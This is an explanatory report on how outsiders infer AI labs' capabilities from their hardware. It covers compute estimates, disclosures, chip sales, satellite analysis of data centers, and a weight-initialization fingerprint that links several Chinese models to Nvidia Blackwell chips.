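# Hardware Choices as Evidence of AI Capability

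## Why would a lab's chips say anything about its models?

AI companies publish little about how they build their models, so outsiders sometimes use a company's chips to infer what its models can probably do. In 2026 they argued over which chips DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used for V4, a language model it released in April. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported a US official's claim that DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's Blackwell, a chip that US rules bar from China. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* credited chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The answer matters for judging how far Chinese labs can go, since a lab that needs Blackwells for its best models can keep up only as long as it can get them.

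### What the chips do

The chips are accelerators, processors designed for AI arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, which include the Hopper generation (such as the H100) and the newer Blackwell. Google designs its own TPUs, Amazon its Trainium chips and Huawei its Ascend chips. A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called parameters or weights. Running it mostly means multiplying big tables of numbers together, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. Most of those multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can do huge numbers of them at once.

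Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number a chip does in a second. Nvidia's V100, now several generations old, peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to *Estimation*, the methods page for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models. Chips don't reach their peak in practice because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts the share of peak speed they achieve, called utilization, at around 30–50% in large training runs.

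The "16-bit" in that figure matters because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which fixes how many bits store each number. Developers train most models in BF16, a 16-bit format, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary*; FP8 and FP4 use eight bits and four. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and it also halves the memory that the numbers take up. An outsider who doesn't know the format can therefore badly misjudge how much compute a model's training used. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical model that its developers trained for a week on a single V100. They didn't report the precision of the arithmetic, and that omission could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

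*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists two limits besides arithmetic speed: how quickly data can move around the machine and how much the memory can hold. In accelerators, both depend largely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor that holds the model while it runs. HBM has improved more slowly than the processors. In an older survey, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years, compared with every 2.3 years for arithmetic speed.

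A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so labs split it across several chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Ordinary networking is too slow for this, so chip designers build special links, such as Nvidia's NVLink and Google's ICI. A scale-up system is a group of chips with links fast enough to run one model almost as a single machine, such as a server with eight chips or a rack with 72. Fast links also distinguish these chips from the graphics cards in gaming computers. Shavit (2023) used this distinction in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring AI training through its hardware, and argued that the largest training runs would be far less efficient without specialized chips. This is much of the reason that counting these chips is worthwhile.

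### Training a model and serving it

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the long first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of predictions to reduce the error. The second stage, post-training, refines the pretrained model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes both stages. DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller on 32 trillion. It then trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the scores they get. Finally, it trained one model to imitate the specialists.

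Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A frontier run requires so much that it keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, which makes the hardware hard to hide or do without.

Serving the finished model to users, or inference, strains the hardware differently. Reading a user's prompt is heavy on arithmetic, because the chip can use each number it fetches from memory many times. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the research institute imec, explains that memory bandwidth limits the speed of writing the answer. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again but does little arithmetic with them. Operators reduce this effect by handling many users' requests together, so that they share each fetch. Google's TPU v5e has 16 GB of HBM and can read about 820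 GB a second, so reading the full memory once takes 19 milliseconds, as *How To Scale Your Model* calculates. An answer of 512 tokens needs 512 such passes, or between nine and ten seconds, and faster arithmetic would hardly shorten it.

For this reason, total FLOP/s is a better measure of a lab's capacity to train models than of its capacity to serve them. The two can grow at quite different rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of findings, reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (serving models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

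Many current models are mixtures of experts, meaning that each token passes through only some of the parameters. The larger V4 model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active for any one token. The arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, but the memory needed depends on the total, since the next token may use any of them. At four bits each, 1.6 trillion parameters fill 800 GB, the whole memory of fifty of those TPUs. DeepSeek stores only part of the model in four bits, so the true figure is somewhat higher. A model's size can therefore mean its total or its active parameters, and different hardware evidence bears on each.

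### From chips to capability in four steps

The reasoning from a lab's hardware to its models' abilities is a chain, and something can go wrong at every link.

1. **Identify the chips.** Analysts use announcements, leaks and sometimes a hardware fingerprint, a numerical trace in a model's weights or outputs that points to the type of chip that produced it. A lab may conceal the answer or give a false one; the US official in the V4 case predicted that DeepSeek would publicly claim to have trained on Huawei's chips, according to a report in Virginia Business.
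2. **Estimate the training compute** from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. Labs seldom publish all three, let alone the utilization, so at least one of the factors is usually a guess.
3. **Estimate the model's possible size** from the memory of the chips that serve it. Memory shows how large a model would fit, and the lab may be serving one that is a good deal smaller.
4. **Estimate capability** from compute and size. Better algorithms, better data or the imitation of another company's model can all raise capability without a single extra chip.

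Capability here means what a model can do, on benchmarks or in real tasks. A common single-number measure of it is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks.

The second step at least has a convention for stating its error. Epoch AI labels a compute figure "confident" if it is 90% sure the figure is within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" for a factor of 10, and "speculative" for a factor of 31. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because the hardware and training time come from secondhand reporting. A factor of 31 in either direction is a very wide range, and it covers only the estimate of compute, not any inference from compute to capability.

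The fourth step has no such convention. Researchers have fitted curves, called scaling laws, that relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. In 2023, Shavit called training compute an indicator of capability, but warned in the same passage that extrapolating these curves did not yet reliably predict what a model would be able to do. Epoch AI similarly holds that benchmark scores follow compute predictably within one family of models, where the developer changes little except the scale, but that the relation is weaker across developers with different data and methods.

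When a developer publishes its model's size and the amount of training data, it is better to calculate the training FLOP from those figures than from chip counts. Epoch AI prefers this method, which avoids guessing at the chips' utilization. Chip counts are most useful for the labs that publish the least, but those counts are also the hardest to check.

### Ceilings and estimates

Hardware evidence can support an upper limit on what a lab could have trained with what it had, or an estimate of what it actually trained.

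A developer's chips limit how large a training run it can carry out. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the same utilization, a training run that would occupy all of Colossus 2 for 100 days would take about 1,430 days at Horinger. That is almost four years, and no lab trains one model for that long. So if a developer had only Horinger, one could rule out such a run without knowing anything about the developer's plans. But one can't tell from Horinger's capacity which models, if any, have been trained there.

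A ceiling is also only as accurate as the chip count it is based on. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. If that median is right, a ceiling for Chinese labs based only on legal imports and domestic production would be about a third too low.

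*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the research group Unemployment Labs, estimates that training V4-Pro would have taken 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, with a range of 750 to 6,000. This assumes that DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwells for two to three months at 35% utilization. The estimate covers only one training run, so DeepSeek could own far more Blackwells.

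A lab's chip count sets only a ceiling on the chips behind its next model. A lab with 100,000 chips may use far fewer for that model, because it also needs chips for experiments and for customers, and the customers' share can be large. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers. A low ceiling is more informative than a high one because it rules out models that would need more chips, while a high ceiling is compatible with nearly any model, including a mediocre one.

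### When a chip finding counts as evidence

Suppose the first step succeeds and we learn that a lab trained its unreleased model on the newest chips. This is evidence of a strong model only to the extent that the finding would have been less likely if the model were weaker. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds that the model is strong are multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the finding if the model is strong divided by its probability if the model is weaker.

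In an invented example, 30 of 100 labs like this one have a strong model and 70 have a weaker one. Among the labs with strong models, 80% trained them on the newest chips, compared with 40% of the other labs, so the likelihood ratio is 2. This means 24 labs with strong models and 28 with weaker ones used the newest chips. Learning that a lab is one of those 52 raises the probability that its model is strong from 30% to 24/52, or about 46%, though a weaker model is still more likely.

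If 80% of the weaker group also has the newest chips, the ratio falls to 1, because the chips are equally common in both groups. The probability then stays at 30%, no matter how certain the finding is or how hard it was to establish.

The evidence is also weaker when it's uncertain whether the lab has the chips. Say the only source is a press report, of a kind that appears 90% of the time when a lab has such chips and 20% of the time when it doesn't. With the first set of numbers, the probability then rises to about 40% instead of 46%.

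Real likelihood ratios are hard to obtain, but some facts constrain them. Epoch AI found that, for leading Nvidia chips from the V100 onward, a median of 3.9 years passed between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Frontier labs evidently keep using chips that are several years old, so finding such chips at a lab is only weak evidence that its models are less capable.

The rule also applies to the argument over which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone can test the model directly, and *DeepSeek-V4* itself places the strongest version roughly three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Once we have test results, knowing which chips were used adds almost nothing about how good V4 is. It would help us estimate how well DeepSeek could have done without Blackwells, which we can't determine from V4's benchmark scores alone.

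## How do outsiders find out which chips a lab uses?

A lab can own chips or rent them from a cloud company, and it can use them to train a model, serve one or run experiments. Outsiders usually want to know which chips trained a particular model, but most public evidence is about who owns chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and instead rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google owns an enormous number of chips, but it also rents chips to customers and uses others for search and advertising, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Its total is therefore a poor guide to how many chips its AI lab, Google DeepMind, has.

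### Technical reports and model cards

The most direct evidence is a developer's own account of how it trained a model, in a technical report or a model card (the page that describes a published model). Almost no other public evidence links particular chips to a particular model. But many developers don't say which chips they used.

Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched for signs of the hardware used to train the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, as of early May 2026. They checked each model's card, linked research paper and code repository, where these existed, using a separate classifier for each source to find words associated with a chip maker. Some words, such as CUDA, the name of Nvidia's programming software, counted as strong evidence and could decide the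 result on their own. When the classifiers found only weaker evidence, a language model decided.

For more than 40% of the models, the search found no sign of which chips were used. It found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of the 3,876 models (41%), and signs of only other makers' chips for less than a fifth. Zhipu AI was the only notable lab whose documentation disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The press had widely reported that DeepSeek trained on them too, but DeepSeek hadn't said so in its model cards or technical reports. Some of this information appears only in Chinese-language announcements, so the audit probably underestimates the share of developers who have named their chips somewhere.

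The Nvidia count is also imprecise. A repository may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model on an Nvidia card, and the audit's list of strong evidence includes some tools that aren't used for training, such as Qualcomm's SNPE, which runs models on phones. Developers may therefore have trained some of the 1,581 models on other chips.

The audit covers only models that anyone can download, so it leaves out the closed models of the leading US labs. For those, Ríos and colleagues used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed ones. They point out that the share reported by the developers themselves will be even lower. Anthropic and OpenAI both have public links to Nvidia, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, but according to Ríos and colleagues, neither discloses which chips it used to train which model or how it divides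 its work among them.

A developer that names its chips may name more than one kind. Amazon used both Trainium and Nvidia chips to train its Nova Pro model, and Baidu used both Ascend and Nvidia chips for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Without the proportions, outsiders can't tell which chips did most of the training computation.

### Released code

Some developers publish code that works only with one family of chips. CUDA code is for Nvidia's chips, the libtpu library is for Google's and CANN is for Huawei's. Anyone who can read code can check which family it was written for, and it's a fairly good sign that the developer has put real work into using those chips. It's an especially good sign for Chinese chips, because their software is bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

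But the work may have gone into serving the model. Ríos and colleagues note that DeepSeek adapted V4 to run well on Huawei's hardware and reportedly serves it on Ascend 950 chips. DeepSeek could have done this after training V4 on Nvidia chips. The finished model might still carry a hardware fingerprint, but finding one requires experiments on the model, not just reading the published code.

### Filings and supply contracts

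Publicly traded companies have to publish financial filings, and they risk lawsuits and penalties if the filings are false. That makes filings more trustworthy than press releases, but most filings are about the companies that own or sell the chips.

SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing gives unusually precise chip counts for the Colossus 2 data center. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX disclosed a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, a second of 110,000 GB300s, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch AI found these counts consistent with the cooling equipment visible at the site. But SpaceX's own AI lab shares the data center with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so we still don't know how many chips each has or which models each has trained there.

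Nvidia wrote in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, but it didn't name the company or give the amount. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the company as very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words.

Supply contracts link labs to chip makers more openly. Peake lists a commitment between OpenAI and the chip maker AMD for six gigawatts' worth of chips, and an agreement for Google to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs. These are plans, and Anthropic may receive far fewer than a million. Chips that arrive next year also can't have been used to train a model released this year. Some contracts cover chips used only for inference, such as those OpenAI gets from Cerebras.

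OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its total computing capacity over time. It reported this capacity as electrical power, with about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, allowing for a delay of up to two quarters before the chips were running. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI made a separate estimate of 1.64 million from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion that year and the going price of renting chips. The close agreement supports the total, but the total covers everything from small experiments to serving ChatGPT.

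### Chip sales and shipments

Outsiders can also start from the companies that make the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates how many of each major type they have sold. The method depends on what each company publishes, and works best for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split that revenue among its products, then divides each product's share by an estimated average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company sold four million Hopper chips for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, $20 billion of Hopper revenue in one quarter would mean 800,000 chips.

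Huang's figures also allow a check on Epoch AI's whole model. He put sales through October 2025, excluding China, at four million Hoppers and three million Blackwells. According to the *Methodology* page for Epoch's sales data, the model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15% too low. Those errors are small for an estimate based on revenue and guessed prices.

Chips that a company designs mainly for its own data centers are harder to count. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based partly on satellite analysis of two large sites and a guess at their share of the total. Amazon then announced that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8. To count Google's TPUs, analysts start with the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and have to guess how much of it came from each generation of chip.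 One revision of these assumptions, recorded in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% but the estimated number of chips by only about 5%.

Estimates for Huawei differ even more. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips of the two main types, while the US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. An analyst estimating the most that Chinese labs could train with domestic chips would get an answer about four times as high using SemiAnalysis's figure as using the department's.

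Sales figures show how many chips exist, and customs records show roughly which countries they went to. Epoch AI estimates from such records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which a count of the chips inside China would miss. This rented capacity amounts to about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press article that cites the South China Morning Post.

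Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

### Satellite images and power estimates

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a large AI data center needs a lot of cooling equipment. This equipment is usually on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Anyone can buy the images, though interpreting them takes skill. SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based analysis to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI publishes its own analysis.

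The method has two main steps, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* page for its data center database sets out as formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the power available to the computers. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. The last two terms add each chip's share of the power used by the rest of its server and by the network.

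The chips are indoors, so unless the owner has named them, Epoch AI infers their type from what the owner was buying shortly before the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s.

Huawei's data center at Horinger shows how this works when the owner hasn't published a full chip count. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, and the site's entry in the database, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, give the steps:

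1. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the North zone have few cooling towers or none, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That leaves four finished buildings with dense cooling.
2. From the type, size and number of the cooling units, Epoch AI estimates that these four could support 286 megawatts of IT power.
3. Reportedly, only about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied, which lowers the figure to 216 megawatts.
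4. Three of the buildings show signs of operation. In some images the cooling fans have colored ghosts, which indicates that they are turning, and in one there seems to be water vapor above a tower. These three buildings account for 170 megawatts. For the fourth, a local government announced a completion filing in September 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in December.
5. Allowing four months between sale and installation, Huawei's sales at the time imply that the buildings hold mostly Ascend 910C chips. The result is about 105,000 of them, plus 8,000 older 910Bs, or roughly 1,500 watts for each chip with its share of the servers and network.
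6. Huawei's disclosures put a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs come to about 80,000 H100-equivalents. With the 910Bs, Epoch AI's total is 81,000.

The 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The central figure is about 7% of the 1.11 million that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in August 2026, but the interval allows anything from 3% to 13%, even if the Colossus 2 figure is exactly right. Horinger is certainly much smaller, but the 7% is only a rough estimate. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 when the fourth building opens and Colossus 2 to reach 1.82 million early in 2027, which would lower the ratio to 6%.

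Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of IT power alone are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it has made larger mistakes. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. As of December 2026, the database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a lab could have a lot of hardware that isn't in it.

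A satellite image doesn't show who uses the chips, either. Horinger probably has many users. For a Google site in Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* infers four types of TPU and lists Google DeepMind as the user, but marks this as speculative. Rental agreements for particular data centers are often secret.

### Leaks and officials' statements

Leaks can reveal what labs and their suppliers keep private, including which chips a lab used for a model, but only a few people can check whether a leak is accurate.

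In September 2026, TechNode (2026) passed on a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia. The information came from people familiar with the project, not from DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The same people said that the chips were for serving models and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on them, so the report isn't evidence that DeepSeek trains its models on Huawei chips. The site isn't due to start partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028.

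A leaked document may also be wrong. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI uses the figure but widens the error range because OpenAI was describing a competitor. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, which, if anything, suggests that the figure is too high, although one might expect OpenAI to understate a rival's capacity. The lower spending could also mean that Anthropic pays less for its computing, since it uses many Trainium and TPU chips, or that it added much of its capacity late in the year.

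Specific leaks are easier to test. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compares a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with technical papers and supply-chain data. Such technical detail can expose a false claim, but a plausible one may still be false.

Government officials may base their claims on unpublished intelligence, as might be the case with the US claims about DeepSeek's Blackwells. Outsiders can then judge those claims only by the officials' track record and motives. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government can't know how China uses computing power without something like a know-your-customer rule, which would require sellers of computing power to identify their customers.

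### Reasons to advertise or hide hardware

A developer may have reasons to keep quiet or mislead people about which chips it used. If a Chinese lab trained a model on chips that US rules bar from China, admitting this could expose its suppliers to prosecution and cut off its supply, but crediting Chinese chips fits the country's push for technological independence. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, has advertised that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

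US labs have commercial reasons to publish some details about their chips and withhold others. A large total impresses investors and customers, which may be why OpenAI publishes its capacity in gigawatts. The chips used for a particular model are more sensitive, because rivals could use them to estimate the model's cost, and suppliers could learn how much the lab depends on them. Chip makers want to show that their products are in demand. When Amazon announced its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, it described them as "fully subscribed" and "landed", though Epoch AI notes that "landed" could mean either running or only delivered.

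These motives affect how strong a statement is as evidence. A Chinese lab that had used Huawei's chips would credit Huawei, but one that had secretly used Blackwells might well do the same, so the claim is weak evidence for either. An admission that a lab had used banned chips would be much stronger evidence, since a lab that hadn't used them would have little reason to say it had.

When a developer doesn't say which chips it used, the reason is hard to infer. In the Hugging Face audit, more than 40% of the popular models had no recoverable sign of their training hardware. Presumably few of their developers were hiding smuggled chips, and many may just not have thought the chips worth mentioning.

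## Can a finished model show which chips produced it?

A model's published weights may reveal which chips produced it, even if the developer doesn't say. On November 12, 2026, Unemployment Labs, led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese developers. US officials and the press had already alleged that two of the four, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, were using Blackwells, without publishing technical evidence. DePue's evidence comes entirely from files that anyone can download.

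Other researchers look for traces in a model's answers instead of its weights. Their methods can identify the chips running a model, but not the chips that trained it.

### How the chip affects the starting values

Before training begins, every weight needs a starting value. Developers use random-looking numbers, which an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator computes from a single number called the seed. The same seed and settings always give the same numbers, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

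A GPU divides this job among many parallel workers, called threads, which run on its processor cores (Nvidia calls these streaming multiprocessors). In *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, Owen (2026) explains that PyTorch, the software library DePue examined, uses 2,048 threads per core if the table of weights is large enough. An H100 has 132 cores, so it uses 270,336 threads. A B200 or B300 has 148 cores and uses 303,104, while a GB200 or GB300 has 152 and uses 311,296.

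Each thread has its own list of numbers, which depends on the seed but not on the chip. The threads take turns in order, each filling the next position in the table with the next number on its list. On a chip with more threads, the second round starts further along the table. In Owen's small example, the first of 48 threads fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

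We can write this as a rule. Count positions, threads and list entries from zero, and let T be the number of threads. Position p then receives entry k from thread j, where

j = p mod T (the remainder when p is divided by T)

k = p ÷ T, rounded down

On an H100, position 300,000 receives the second number from thread 29,664, because 300,000 − 270,336 = 29,664. On a B200, it receives the first number from thread 300,000. With the same seed, the two chips produce the same values for the first 270,336 positions and, coincidences aside, different values after that. Large tables of weights can have hundreds of millions of positions, so nearly all of their starting values depend on the thread count.

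The layout reveals only the number of threads, and therefore the number of cores. It can't distinguish chips with the same number of cores, such as the B200 and B300.

### What survives training

Training changes most of these values, but it changes some very little. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and developers may reserve some tokens that never appear in the training text. The rows for those tokens can stay almost exactly as they were before training. According to Owen, DePue reports that the other weights keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values.

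There is independent evidence that random starting values remain detectable after training on trillions of tokens. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that a language model favors certain tokens even before training, and that the seed determines which ones. These preferences form a fingerprint, called a SeedPrint, that remains detectable throughout training. To find it, the researchers give a model many inputs, average its outputs and pick out the dimensions with the highest averages. They then test statistically whether two models share these preferences, which would suggest that one descends from the other. *DistDNA* (2026), another paper on fingerprinting language models, cites a separate paper on SeedPrints by Tong, Wang and colleagues.

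Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on identical data and could still tell which model had written a text. A different random seed alone could be enough to make the models distinguishable. This is less direct evidence about starting values, because a seed can also determine other things, such as the order of the training data.

These studies identify models or seeds, not chips. They make it more plausible that starting values leave lasting traces, but the link between those traces and a particular chip depends on DePue's own tests.

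### Searching for a match

The group didn't know which seed or thread count a developer had used, so it searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced the traces in the published weights. It then tested that combination, unchanged, on weights it had kept out of the search.

Unemployment Labs measures the strength of a match in sigma, the number of standard deviations above the level that unrelated numbers would typically reach. If chance matches follow a normal distribution, a single comparison has about one chance in 740 of reaching 3 sigma. But a search through 6 trillion combinations will produce much stronger matches by chance, and the group expects the best of them to reach about 8 sigma. (An exact normal distribution would put it a little above 7, so the group's figure is slightly cautious.) A match of 8 sigma is therefore almost no evidence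 in this search, though it would be overwhelming if someone had tried only one combination.

The best match for each of the six models is at least 49 sigma, and the highest is 1,385. No individual test the group reports falls below 20 sigma. On a normal distribution, the probability of reaching 49 sigma in one comparison has more than 500 zeros after the decimal point. Allowing for 6 trillion attempts removes only about 13 of those zeros.

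Such high figures are possible because weak traces add up over many weights. A correlation of r across n independent values has a significance of roughly r × √n sigma. A correlation of 0.01 is undetectable in any single weight, but over 100 million weights it would give 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 sigma.

The sigma figures rule out luck, but not a wrong assumption. If a different chip could produce the same layout, the match would be just as strong. So the method's performance on known hardware matters more than whether a match is 49 sigma or 1,385.

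### Tests on known hardware

SecurityLab's *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (2026), a Russian news article, describes the group's attempt to recreate the starting values of two of the six models on physical chips. Standard PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those rows matched in every bit. An H100 couldn't reproduce the values. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows from the seed that the search had recovered.

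The exact matches are the most persuasive results in the study. Hundreds of rows that match to the last bit are very hard to explain unless the seed and layout are right, whereas a faint correlation across millions of weights depends on a statistical argument.

Unemployment Labs also applied its method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results matched every time. Even a method that is wrong for 12% of models would get all 24 right about 5% of the time, so the test rules out a high error rate but not one of a few percent. The most relevant of these models may be Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra, because it's a Blackwell model. Its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and the weights match a chip with 152 cores, as expected for a GB200.

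### Which models match Blackwell

All four developers appear to have moved from Nvidia's older Hopper generation to Blackwell. For each developer, the table shows the last Hopper match that Unemployment Labs lists before the first Blackwell match.

| Developer | Latest listed Hopper match | Blackwell matches | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
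| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 |
| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

The six Blackwell models may come from only five separate pretraining runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and the group thinks it may be K3 with more post-training.

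Some Chinese developers don't seem to have switched. The newest models that the group could read from Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Zhipu (which makes GLM), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. The Hugging Face audit by Ríos and colleagues found that Zhipu had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Both findings can be true, because a developer can use different chips for different models or for different stages of one model. One model's fingerprint therefore doesn't show which chips the whole company uses.

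For Meituan's LongCat-2.0, the group found no Nvidia fingerprint. This fits Meituan's statement that it trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods" (ASICs are chips designed for one kind of task), but it's much weaker evidence than a match would be. A missing fingerprint could also mean that too little of the starting values survived, or that the developer created them in a way the search didn't cover. How much the absence should count depends on how often the method finds nothing in models trained on Nvidia chips. A developer that expects this analysis might also remove or avoid such traces.

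### Training and initialization

A match identifies the chips used for initialization, the step that generates a model's starting values. The developer could have used other chips for some or all of the training.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* went further, calling the findings strong evidence that the developers had used Blackwells for training. Unemployment Labs writes in its summary that the fingerprint supports this inference "without proving" it, but its first main finding is that the six models look "Blackwell-trained".

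It is reasonable to infer that the chips that initialized a model also trained it, because developers usually initialize a model at the start of a training run, on the same machines. For the 24 known models, the traces of initialization matched the hardware the developers had disclosed. But those developers were willing to name their chips, and the pattern may be less reliable for developers that have a reason not to.

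Initialization also takes very little computing compared with training, so a developer with only a few Blackwells could do it. A match therefore can't show how many Blackwells a developer had, or what share of the training ran on them. The group based its estimate of roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells per run on the size of the models and their training data, and assumed that the chips that initialized each model also trained it.

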